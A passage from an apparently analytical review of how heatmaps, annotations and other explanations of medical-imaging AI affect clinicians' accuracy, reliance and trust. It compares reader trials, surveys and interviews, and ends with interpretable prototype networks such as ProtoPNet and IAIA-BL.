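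### Boxes and prototype comparisons

A Johns Hopkins University trial published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. The 220 participating physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine) each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI tool, which was right on six and wrong on two. One group saw boxes around the regions said to support the advice. The other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's radiograph, with a note that the tool had identified the two as similar.

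When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes gave the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparison films. The biggest gain was on a film showing a fractured rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with a comparison film. A rib fracture is easy to overlook but fairly easy to confirm once someone points to it, so a box can help even if physicians learn nothing about the model from it.

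When the advice was wrong, physicians were correct in 23.6% of cases with boxes (45 of 191) and 26.1% with comparison films (62 of 238), a difference that was not significant. A rough calculation from the counts puts the effect of boxes between 11 percentage points worse and 6 points better, without adjusting for each physician contributing two cases. Which group did better varied by film. When the tool wrongly reported pneumonia on a normal film, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes and 11 of 28 with comparison films reached the right answer. When it reported a nodule instead of the rib fracture, 6 of 27 with boxes and 2 of 31 with comparison films did.

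The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice, which they call "simple trust" and describe roughly as "reliance without verification". Simple trust was higher when the advice came with boxes, including when the advice was wrong. But the measure may exaggerate the lack of checking. Every physician opened the radiograph before seeing the advice, and looking inside a box takes less time than comparing two whole films, so physicians who agreed quickly could still have checked.

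Physicians in the two groups rated the advice about equally useful, so they do not seem to have noticed any difference in how it influenced them. Because no group received advice without an explanation, we can't tell whether the boxes increased over-reliance or the comparison films reduced it. Expert radiologists drew all the boxes, so the trial shows how physicians respond to a neat, well-placed mark, whereas a Grad-CAM map is often blurred and may be in the wrong place.

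### Heatmaps opened before the advice

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a control group in which heatmaps made no detectable difference. In the experiment, 92 radiologists graded both breasts in 15 mammography examinations. Each radiologist could consult 30 AI suggestions, eight of which were wrong by one or two BI-RADS categories. Some radiologists could see only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open a heatmap and a chart of case attributes, such as age and the shape of the mass. Other groups had all of these aids and first watched videos intended to change their attitude to AI.

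The radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference to their errors. But the 92 people were split into seven groups of only about 13, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also recorded what the radiologists clicked on. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where one was available. The most common sequence, in 52% of cases, was to open the heatmap before the suggestion. In that order, the heatmap guides where the radiologist searches, and it may have shaped their opinion before they saw the advice. They can't be using it to check the suggestion, because the suggestion is still hidden.

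The wrong suggestions concerned the grade of a finding. A heatmap can show where a lump is, but it gives little help in deciding whether the lump belongs in category 3 or 4. In this experiment, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand around the area most likely to be diseased. A reader could look at a correctly placed map and still accept a wrong grade.

### Heatmaps, text or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used heatmaps closer to those that real software would produce. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant reviewed 80 radiographs in four blocks of 20 and decided whether a finding suggested by the AI was present. One block had no explanation, one had Grad-CAM maps, one had a written explanation, and one had both. The order of the blocks was random. All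 the advice came from the same trained network, and the researchers chose cases so that 70% of it was correct.

Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. These ratings don't measure the explanation's faithfulness or whether the advice is right. If the network mistakes one lung disease for another, its map can still highlight the diseased area, and a radiologist may rate the map highly.

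Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (no explanation, heatmap, text, or both). When the advice was wrong, readers were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a relatively correct text than when it came with no explanation. Readers still preferred the written explanations and ranked heatmaps last.

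The effect of a heatmap depended on whether its quality matched the quality of the advice. When correct advice came with a poor heatmap, or incorrect advice with a good one, readers were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. This is the closest to direct evidence that plausible heatmaps can mislead clinicians, although the figure combines both kinds of mismatch. The result was significant at the 5% level, but Kayser and colleagues tested many comparisons.

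When the quality of the advice and the explanation matched, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 4.5 points over heatmaps alone. Subtracting the two suggests that heatmaps alone gained about 1.8 points. On those figures, heatmaps would lower accuracy overall once more than about 27% of cases were mismatched, because

$$0.73 \times 1.8 \approx 0.27 \times 4.9$$

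The estimates are too uncertain to use this as a threshold, but they show why it matters how often wrong outputs come with plausible maps. In the Hanoi films described earlier, 56.6% of one network's flags were false. If most of those false flags had plausible maps, the share of mismatched cases would be far above 27%.

In Kayser and colleagues' sample, wrong advice generally came with less correct explanations, so a poor map helped readers recognize an error. The team selected cases to include a wide range of explanation quality. Clinicians would see fewer of these poor maps in a hospital where the maps nearly always highlight the lung.

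### The same explanation for lay people and clinicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026. Participants saw a prediction with its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: similar images, a heatmap, or text from a large language model.

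According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Text from a language model increased their confidence even when the AI was wrong. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and were most accurate when they saw the prediction with no explanation. Both results suggest that explanations work partly by persuading people, which raises accuracy only when the AI is more accurate than they are.

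Xu, the lead author, said in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. That may be true, but this study cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, because the lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous while the clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions.

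### Trials in which explanations helped

Some trials have found clear benefits, particularly when the AI was right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a trial in which internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest radiographs significantly better with annotated advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. The advice in that comparison was correct, so the result does not show how annotations affect readers when the AI is wrong. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (*P* = 0.013). The improvement was unrelated to their experience.

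The strongest evidence for annotations comes from a trial on bleeding inside the skull, reported in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 125 participants, from ten countries, read 50 head CT scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 participants were expert radiologists, 75 were other physicians or trainees, and 80% of the advice was correct.

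Gaube and colleagues found that readers lost more accuracy overall by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Readers tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with a bleed. Compared with unaided reading, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). That figure includes the benefit of the correct prediction, so it overstates the effect of the annotations. Annotations did not make reading significantly faster.

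*Calibrating Reliance* supports the finding on under-reliance with simulations involving more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and endoscopy. Participants made their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Participants failed to use good advice more often than they used bad advice, and failing to use good advice hurt their performance more.

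Neither result shows that heatmaps help readers resist wrong advice. That claim rests mainly on *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026). Six breast radiologists at one centre in Milan read 200 mammography examinations unaided, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and Grad-CAM maps, at least a month apart. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category without telling the readers.

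AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often the readers adopted these altered recommendations:

| When the advice appeared | AI advice alone | AI advice with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reader's own decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the reader's own decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

These falls would be a remarkable result if the heatmaps caused them. The least experienced readers improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. But two features of the design make the size of the benefit doubtful.

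The first problem is the fixed order of the sessions. When the heatmaps appeared, the readers had already seen every examination twice and worked with an AI that was wrong on many of them. They could have remembered some cases or become more sceptical of the advice. A month's gap reduces the effect of memory but does not remove it, and it does not undo what the readers had learned about the AI. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the order of their sessions.

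Altering the advice creates another difficulty, because changing the category on the screen does not change the network's Grad-CAM map. Unless the researchers also altered the maps, the readers saw a heatmap for the original output beside a different recommendation. AuntMinnieEurope describes the maps as showing the model's areas of attention and mentions no alteration.

Suppose the network detects a suspicious lump and suggests category 4, but the researchers change the displayed category to 3. The map would still highlight the lump, which might prompt the reader to overrule the lower grade. If the network itself had underrated the lump, the map and the grade would both come from the same faulty calculation, and the map might also make the lump look harmless. A heatmap may therefore help readers catch altered grades without helping them catch the network's own errors. The mismatch between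 map and grade may not explain the whole result, however, because Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also combined altered grades with maps drawn around the likely disease and found no benefit.

There is also a puzzle in the statistics. The counts for advice shown first give an odds ratio of

$$\frac{32/148}{65/115} \approx 0.38$$

AuntMinnieEurope reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%, rather than to 18%. Adjustment can change an estimate, but such a large shift towards no effect is unexpected when the same readers see the same cases in every phase. The interval is also about half as wide as those 360 readings would give if they were independent. Repeated readings of the same cases can narrow an interval, and a model fitted to all the examinations instead of only the altered ones might explain both discrepancies,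 but AuntMinnieEurope does not reconcile the figures. Both the raw and adjusted figures indicate a benefit, but its size is less certain than the headline of "roughly half" suggests.

Half the cases in Pesapane and colleagues' test set were cancers, and the comparison between experience groups used six readers, two per group. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers regard the study as a demonstration that bias can be changed, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening.

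### Why the results differ

The finding that under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance seems to contradict the large effects of wrong advice in the other trials. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the error rate on cases with wrong advice from the total number of errors. In the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists were wrong on 22% of breasts when the suggestion was right and on 72% when it was wrong. The table applies those two rates to 100 suggestions from systems of different quality.

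| Wrong suggestions per 100 | Errors when the suggestion was right | Errors when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 27, as in their experiment | 16 | 19 |
| 20, as in the head CT trial | 18 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 7 |

If readers behave the same way in all three rows, most errors follow wrong advice in the top row and correct advice in the other two. A system that is usually right gives doctors many chances to reject good advice and few to accept bad advice. Readers can therefore be strongly biased towards the system's advice when it is wrong and still make more errors overall by rejecting advice that is correct. The calculation is rough, because some of these radiologists never opened the suggestion and readers may trust the system more as its errors become rarer. It also counts every error equally, although a missed cancer can do far more harm than an unnecessary recall.

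The value of a mark also depends on whether it helps the reader find something. An annotation on a small bleed or a fractured rib directs readers to a finding they can then see for themselves, which explains why marks helped most when the advice was correct and the finding was hard to spot. A physician looking at a rash already knows where it is, so a heatmap over it adds little. This may be one reason why clinicians in the dermatology study did best without explanations. The benefit in the head CT trial is therefore compatible with the critics' argument that showing a location does not explain a prediction, because the annotation could help a reader find the bleed without showing why the network had predicted one.

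The trials also produced wrong advice in different ways. The Nottingham researchers and Kayser and colleagues used real mistakes by trained networks. The Michigan team trained models to be biased, so the maps matched a real fault in the network. The Johns Hopkins team used wrong diagnoses that a panel of radiologists had written earlier and drew boxes to match, which makes the explanation unusually neat. Pesapane and colleagues changed only the recommendation, so the map may have contradicted it. The experiments with real mistakes or trained biases are more relevant than those with invented mistakes for a hospital that wants to know what Grad-CAM will do when its own software errs.

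It is less clear whether readers should see the AI's output before or after forming their own opinion. HospiMedica reports that clinicians and lay people relied more on the AI when explanations came first. But in the Milan study, readers adopted wrong advice almost as often when they had already made a decision (33.9%) as when they had not (36.1%). The Johns Hopkins physicians also looked at the radiograph before seeing the advice, though they did not have to record a diagnosis first. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of their diagnoses were still wrong.

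Averages can also hide differences between individual clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but the effect of adding explanations varied among sonographers. The near-zero average effect in Kayser and colleagues' overall comparison could likewise combine readers who benefited with readers who did worse.

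### The trials compared

The experiments that compared AI advice with a heatmap to the same advice without one best show what heatmaps add. Boxes, outlines and other annotations also mark a location, but readers may respond to them differently.

| Trial | Readers and task | Explanation | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, mammograms | None | Correct grades fell to between 19.8% and 45.5% with wrong advice | Simulated AI with many errors |
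| Nottingham | 10 readers, mammograms | Outlines with scores | Sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the AI missed | Unaided round always first |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 9 readers, brain scans | Annotations | False marks swayed inexperienced readers most | Few readers at each level of experience |
| Michigan | 457 hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | Heatmap or none | Biased advice cost 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 without; difference not significant | Three biased cases per clinician |
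| Johns Hopkins | 220 physicians, chest radiographs | Boxes or comparison films | Accuracy with wrong advice 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with comparison films; difference not significant | Boxes drawn by experts; no group without explanations |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 radiologists, mammograms | None, heatmap, or heatmap with case attributes | No significant difference between explanations | Small groups; heatmaps drawn by hand |
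| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students, chest radiographs | None, Grad-CAM, text, or both | Heatmaps cost 4.9 points when their quality did not match the advice | Many comparisons; selected cases |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people and 153 physicians, skin disease | None, similar images, heatmap, or text | Explanations helped lay people; physicians did best without them | Different tasks for the two groups |
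| AuntMinnieEurope, chest radiograph trial | Radiologists and other physicians | Annotations | Annotated advice helped non-radiologists | Benefit shown only for correct advice |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists, melanoma | None or dermatologist-like explanations | Higher accuracy with explanations | Overall accuracy does not separate right from wrong advice |
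| Gaube and colleagues | 125 physicians and trainees, head CT | No AI, prediction, or prediction with annotations | Annotations reduced under-reliance, which cost more than over-reliance | Simulated reading, not emergency practice |
| *Calibrating Reliance* | Over 300 professionals, six settings | AI second opinion | Failure to use good advice was the larger problem | Does not isolate the effect of heatmaps |
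| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 radiologists, mammograms | None or Grad-CAM | Adoption of wrong advice shown first fell from 36.1% to 17.8% | Fixed order; maps may have contradicted the altered advice |
| *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* | 10 sonographers, age of pregnancy | Comparison with stored examples | Effect of explanations varied between clinicians | Few readers |

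## How clinicians judge heatmaps: surveys, interviews and observed behaviour

The reader experiments recorded what clinicians decided when they saw AI advice. Researchers have also used surveys and interviews to ask clinicians what makes a system or a heatmap convincing. The answers are useful, but people do not always notice what influenced them, as was apparently the case with the Johns Hopkins physicians.

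### Explainability and stated accuracy

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, studied trust by having 275 Spanish healthcare professionals each evaluate 16 vignettes (short descriptions of hypothetical situations) involving clinical AI. The vignettes varied three signals about outcomes (the system's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis) and five about process (a familiar interface, explainability, consensus in the team, supervision and personalization).

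A statistical model then gave each signal a coefficient, which is the change in the trust rating when that signal rises by one unit with the others held constant. The coefficient was 0.71 for a familiar interface, 0.64 for team consensus, 0.63 for explainability and only 0.10 for stated accuracy. These are changes in rating units, not percentages, and their practical size depends on the rating scale, so comparing the signals is more informative. If one unit means a step from the weaker to the stronger version of each signal, explainability raised trust about six times as much as stated accuracy. Participants would then rate an explainable system with the lower accuracy 0.53 above an unexplained one with the higher accuracy.

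The comparison also depends on how much each signal was varied. Raising a stated accuracy from 88% to 92% should affect trust less than raising it from 60% to 95%. Ríos-Díaz attributes 80.3% of the total effect to the process signals, but five of the eight signals were process signals, so they would have accounted for 62.5% even if all eight had mattered equally.

Unlike clinicians in a reading room, participants responding to the vignettes had no real patient to harm, and they read about the system's accuracy instead of discovering it through its mistakes. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which used vignettes to study patients, also acknowledges that its scenarios did not specify whether the AI agreed with the physician, although agreement affects trust. The Spanish result concerns explainability in general, so it doesn't show how much a heatmap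 on an X-ray would add.

Judging 16 scenarios in a row may also draw attention to whatever varies between them, whereas a doctor at work usually judges only one system. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* divided 68 clinicians among three scenarios. Average explainability ratings differed significantly between scenarios, ranging from 3.92 to 4.54. Trustworthiness ratings were lower and did not differ significantly. The study was too small to detect any but large effects, so explainability may still have had a smaller influence on trust.

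Clinicians give a different answer when asked directly what matters. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as reasons for trust, though the professionals still wanted explanations. The two results are compatible, because a professional could sensibly ignore a percentage in a scenario but insist on a clinical trial. People may also give the answer that sounds most responsible when asked about their priorities, then respond to other things when they rate a particular system.

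Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing workflow, which a heatmap doesn't show. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little support for dealing with errors.

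### The physicians who trusted false diagnoses

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people about ways of explaining an AI diagnosis. They call all 33 physicians, although 15% were medical students. Only 12% specialized in radiology. Of all participants, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and 64% strongly agreed. Participants then rated eight kinds of explanation, and the option of no explanation, from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings for four of these options.

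| | No explanation | Heatmap | Box | Box with written report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.24 | 2.73 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
| Completeness | 1.85 | 2.03 | 2.91 | 3.91 |
| Speed | 2.64 | 2.06 | 3.36 | 3.82 |
| Applicability | 2.64 | 2.42 | 3.55 | 3.88 |

People can therefore want an explanation without wanting a heatmap. The participants rated heatmaps below no explanation on everything except completeness. Yet Wagner and Schlippe report the most false diagnoses with heatmaps, so disliking them did not protect participants from error. However, each kind of explanation came with only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, and the heatmaps may simply have accompanied harder films.

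The paper states that "50% of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses", but this figure probably doesn't count people. With 33 participants, the closest possible shares are 48% (16 people) and 52% (17 people). The figure may instead be a share of all answers, pooled over the different explanations. For the best-rated explanation, the box with a report, the paper gives 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses, which also don't match whole numbers out of 33. They do match 21 and 13 out of 66, the total if each person's answers to the correct and the incorrect advice were pooled. If so, some of the false diagnoses came after correct advice and were not caused by trusting a false AI diagnosis.

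Other percentages in the paper are also unreliable. It describes a rating of 2.76 as 27% higher than 2.64, when the difference is about 5%. The survey shows that many participants gave wrong answers when shown AI output. But without their unaided answers to the same films, we don't know how many errors the AI caused, so "half of physicians trust false AI" is not a safe summary.

Surveys of trust also differ in what they measure. The questions collected in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare (2025)* range from "Do you trust in AI?" to whether an application "enhances my trust in AI predictions". The first is about a general attitude, while the second is about a change in the respondent's trust, and its wording encourages agreement. Neither answer shows how far a doctor relies on the software. One study in the review came closer to measuring reliance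 by tracking a behavioural measure of trust as the AI made errors.

### When a plausible map changes a decision

Interviews with radiologists who had just used a system provide more specific evidence. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists at one institute to classify 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. All the lesions were in BI-RADS category 4, which means they were suspicious enough to biopsy, and the biopsies supplied the correct answers. The radiologists first judged the images unaided, then saw an occlusion heatmap, and then saw the network's prediction and its certainty. They could change their answer at each step.

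All four said that the prediction and its certainty affected their trust. They also said that a certainty of 70–80% together with a plausible heatmap made them revise their initial decision. Three of the four valued the heatmap as a way to check the algorithm's quality, and the more experienced radiologists particularly liked being able to judge whether the heatmap was plausible.

The radiologists' performance gives less support to the heatmap. Their accuracy was 75.0% unaided, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% once the prediction and certainty were added. Only the last gain was significant. When they changed an answer based on the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time, although 64.2% of all their changes were right. Each radiologist changed an answer only about 21 times, so the 55% is based on few decisions and may not differ from chance. The study also had no stage that showed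 the certainty without the heatmap, so we can't tell whether a plausible heatmap added anything to the certainty figure.

A certainty of 70–80% from the network is a rather weak reason for a radiologist to abandon a considered judgement. The network detected 76% of malignant lesions and correctly classified 70% of benign ones, so it was right about 73% of the time, slightly less often than the radiologists. Even if its stated certainty matched its accuracy, a certainty of 75% would be no better than the radiologists' average accuracy. It could still help when a radiologist was unsure about a lesion.

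Jungmann and colleagues also cropped every mammogram to a box around the lesion, as detection software might do, so the maps had little opportunity to look wrong by, for example, highlighting a marker in the corner of the film. The radiologists found the maps unintuitive at first, because the maps mostly highlighted the rim of the tumour, whereas the radiologists were looking for features such as asymmetry and distorted tissue. They became more comfortable with the maps during the study, which can happen without any evidence that the maps are faithful. Users of a nurse-scheduling tool in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling (2026)* similarly became more confident with repeated use, and a familiar interface had the largest effect on trust in the Spanish vignettes.

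The radiologists were not naive about the risks. Half expected AI to make people more careless, but none expected radiologists' performance to drop.

With four participants, even a unanimous answer is weak evidence about radiologists in general. Even if the four had been chosen at random, the true share of radiologists who would give that answer could be as low as about 40%. The study's correlations with personality are even weaker evidence. Jungmann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between neuroticism and the number of changed answers, but it is based on only four data points and is the highest of ten such correlations.

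### Maps that clinicians reject

Clinicians sometimes disagree with heatmaps. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) showed Grad-CAM maps of arm, hand and shoulder films to 12 British radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports. Each radiographer read 18 examinations, marked any abnormality, and then compared the heatmap with their own marking. For abnormal examinations, they disagreed with the heatmap 45.8% of the time and fully agreed 22.2% of the time. They rarely said the AI would change their minds.

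Disagreement with the diagnosis does not explain most of the radiographers' disagreement with the maps, since the AI's classification of normal or abnormal matched their majority view on 26 of 30 examinations. Many readers therefore agreed with the diagnosis but thought the map highlighted the wrong place. As in the localization tests, either the network or Grad-CAM could have caused the mismatch.

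We can't tell how often the radiographers were right to reject a map, because the study used their own majority view as the correct answer. They also did not agree closely with one another. On the six examinations that all 12 read, their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,371 MRI images of healthy and affected muscles to diagnose distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. The model combined a network that processes the whole image with one that focuses on local detail, partly to produce better saliency maps. Seven expert radiologists outlined the disease themselves, commented on the maps, and rated their satisfaction and trust. The model classified images accurately, but the radiologists' feedback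 and the technical tests both revealed gaps in the maps' anatomical specificity and clinical usefulness.

Radiologists need to know which muscle is affected, because this disease usually affects only one or two muscle groups in a slice. A patch over half the limb doesn't show them that, even if the diagnosis is right. The whole-image network uses a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell spans a seventh of the picture's width and height and can contain several muscles. The test of the muscle maps was small, with only five images that a senior radiologist had outlined as a reference, so it can identify complaints but not how common they would be.

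### Trust follows agreement

The breast radiologists and the radiographers reacted in opposite ways, but both groups may have trusted a map when it agreed with their own view of the image. *Is Ignorance Bliss? (2023)* tested this by varying how faithful explanations were and how well they matched expert knowledge. Doctors' trust consistently depended on the match with their knowledge, while laypeople tended to base theirs on faithfulness, though not always significantly. One doctor wrote that seeing the heatmap when the diagnosis was already known was "more important than any F value stats", referring to a statistical measure of the model's accuracy.

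In the radiographer study, too, trust correlated more strongly with agreement with the heatmap (0.52 to 0.58, depending on the formula) than with agreement with the diagnosis (0.31 to 0.37). The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the radiographers seldom disagreed with the diagnosis, and such limited variation can lower a correlation.

Agreement can be a good reason for trust. Suppose a radiologist and a program each classify 75% of lumps correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 56.25% of lumps and both wrong on 6.25%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, because some lumps are difficult for both. Agreement about location is much less useful, because a map can mark the right lump even when the program's diagnosis is wrong.

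This explains how clinicians can lose trust in an accurate model when its map looks bad and trust a faulty one when its map looks good. Misplaced trust is harder to discover because clinicians take another look at the film when the map is odd, but not when it highlights the spot they expected.

Clinicians can lose trust in a poor system without learning which of its outputs are wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with a network that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. Each participant read three examinations, seeing heatmaps first and then the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. Nobody told them the correct answers, but their trust fell during the study, which was reasonable given how weak the system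 was. The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students read films with an abnormality.

### A first look without the map

Clinicians can also use a heatmap after forming their own impression. In *Co-Annotator*, Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026) built a system for ophthalmology residents (doctors training as eye specialists). The residents looked for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and leak in the retina, on cross-sectional scans with five slices per eye. A right click switched a coloured overlay on or off, so a resident could examine the scan unaided and then use the overlay as a check. The residents consistently wanted guidance to appear only after this first look, and they preferred two or three precise hotspots to diffuse colour.

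These preferences fit the complaints about the muscle maps. The order differs from the one Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues observed, in which radiologists most often opened the heatmap before the AI's suggestion. A resident who has already found some fluid can compare that finding with the overlay. It is unclear from the Milan mammography study whether this prevents over-reliance.

In an earlier study, the overlay alone did not make 11 residents faster while they used it, though they were faster after it was removed. Eight residents later used it with an editable draft description of the scan and made 40% more correct diagnoses per minute, with no loss of accuracy. Because they used the two together, this gain is only weak evidence of the overlay's own effect. Residents were already highly accurate without help, which left few errors for either kind of guidance to cause or prevent.

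The overlay also differs from an ordinary saliency map. Li and colleagues recorded where eight experts looked on 138 images and trained the network both to diagnose correctly and to match its attention to the experts' gaze. The overlay should therefore be a useful guide to where an expert would look. But because the network was trained to match expert gaze, a doctor should not take the resemblance as independent evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

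None of these studies observed heatmap use in routine care, where a reader may have dozens of films waiting and can ignore the map. Viewing software could record when a reader opens the map, how long it stays open, and whether the report changes afterwards. Researchers would also need each patient's final diagnosis to tell whether those changes were right.

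## Models built to be interpretable

In most of these studies, clinicians judged visual explanations that software had added to a network nobody could interpret. Developers can instead constrain the network itself so that a person can follow at least the last steps to its output. Rudin argues that such models should replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions and that accuracy need not suffer. Their accuracy on medical images is encouraging, but the tests have been small. Doctors may also still miss errors even when they can follow the last steps.

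### Rudin's proposal

Rudin calls a model interpretable if its developers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. The right restriction depends on the field. For a table of patient data, developers may limit the number of variables, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. For images, she favours comparison with past cases.

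Rudin also considers a weaker rule than the ban on black boxes described earlier. It would allow a black box but require its seller to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that a hospital could see how much more accurate the black box is. She admits that the ban could drive companies out of useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. She expects resistance too, because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not so easily for a formula that anyone can copy.

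The ban applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so it would change little if such models were usually worse. Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, and her evidence is strongest for data whose variables already have a meaning. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results to find and correct faults in the data. In criminal justice, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences matched COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors. Cinà and colleagues mention a stroke model that was as accurate as the best algorithms and as easy to read as the scoring sheets doctors already use.

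The individual pixels of a radiograph have no meaning on their own. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images and claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. They do this by keeping a deep network for the early steps and making the later ones understandable. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this moderate interpretability. He doubts that strongly interpretable models, such as decision trees, can match the best networks at reading images.

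### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of the training images. Chen, Li and colleagues developed it on photographs of 200 bird species (*This Looks Like That*, 2018).

The early layers of the network, which are those of an ordinary convolutional network, turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes what the network detected there. The network also learns ten prototypes for each species, each a list of the same length. During training, the program replaces every prototype with the closest cell from a training image of the same species. Each prototype therefore corresponds to a patch of a real photograph, such as the head of a particular woodpecker.

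For a new image, the program computes the squared distance *d* between a prototype and each cell, then converts it to a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. Squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give scores of about 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6. The program keeps the best score for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results for each species. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bird's head scores 6.499 against a red-bellied woodpecker's head, and its wing scores 4.392 against the woodpecker's wing. With weights of 1, the two matches would add about 10.9 points to the red-bellied woodpecker's total.

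Unlike a Grad-CAM map, these matches are part of the computation. If a similarity score changes, the species score changes by a known amount, and the points on the list add up exactly to the total. This is true only of the last stage, and the step from pixels to grid cells is as hard to interpret as in any other deep network.

### Prototypes for breast masses

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to mammograms. The researchers first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet, which classified the validation images accurately, but its matches lay in parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis. The interpretable design did not prevent the network from learning shortcuts, though it helped the developers notice them.

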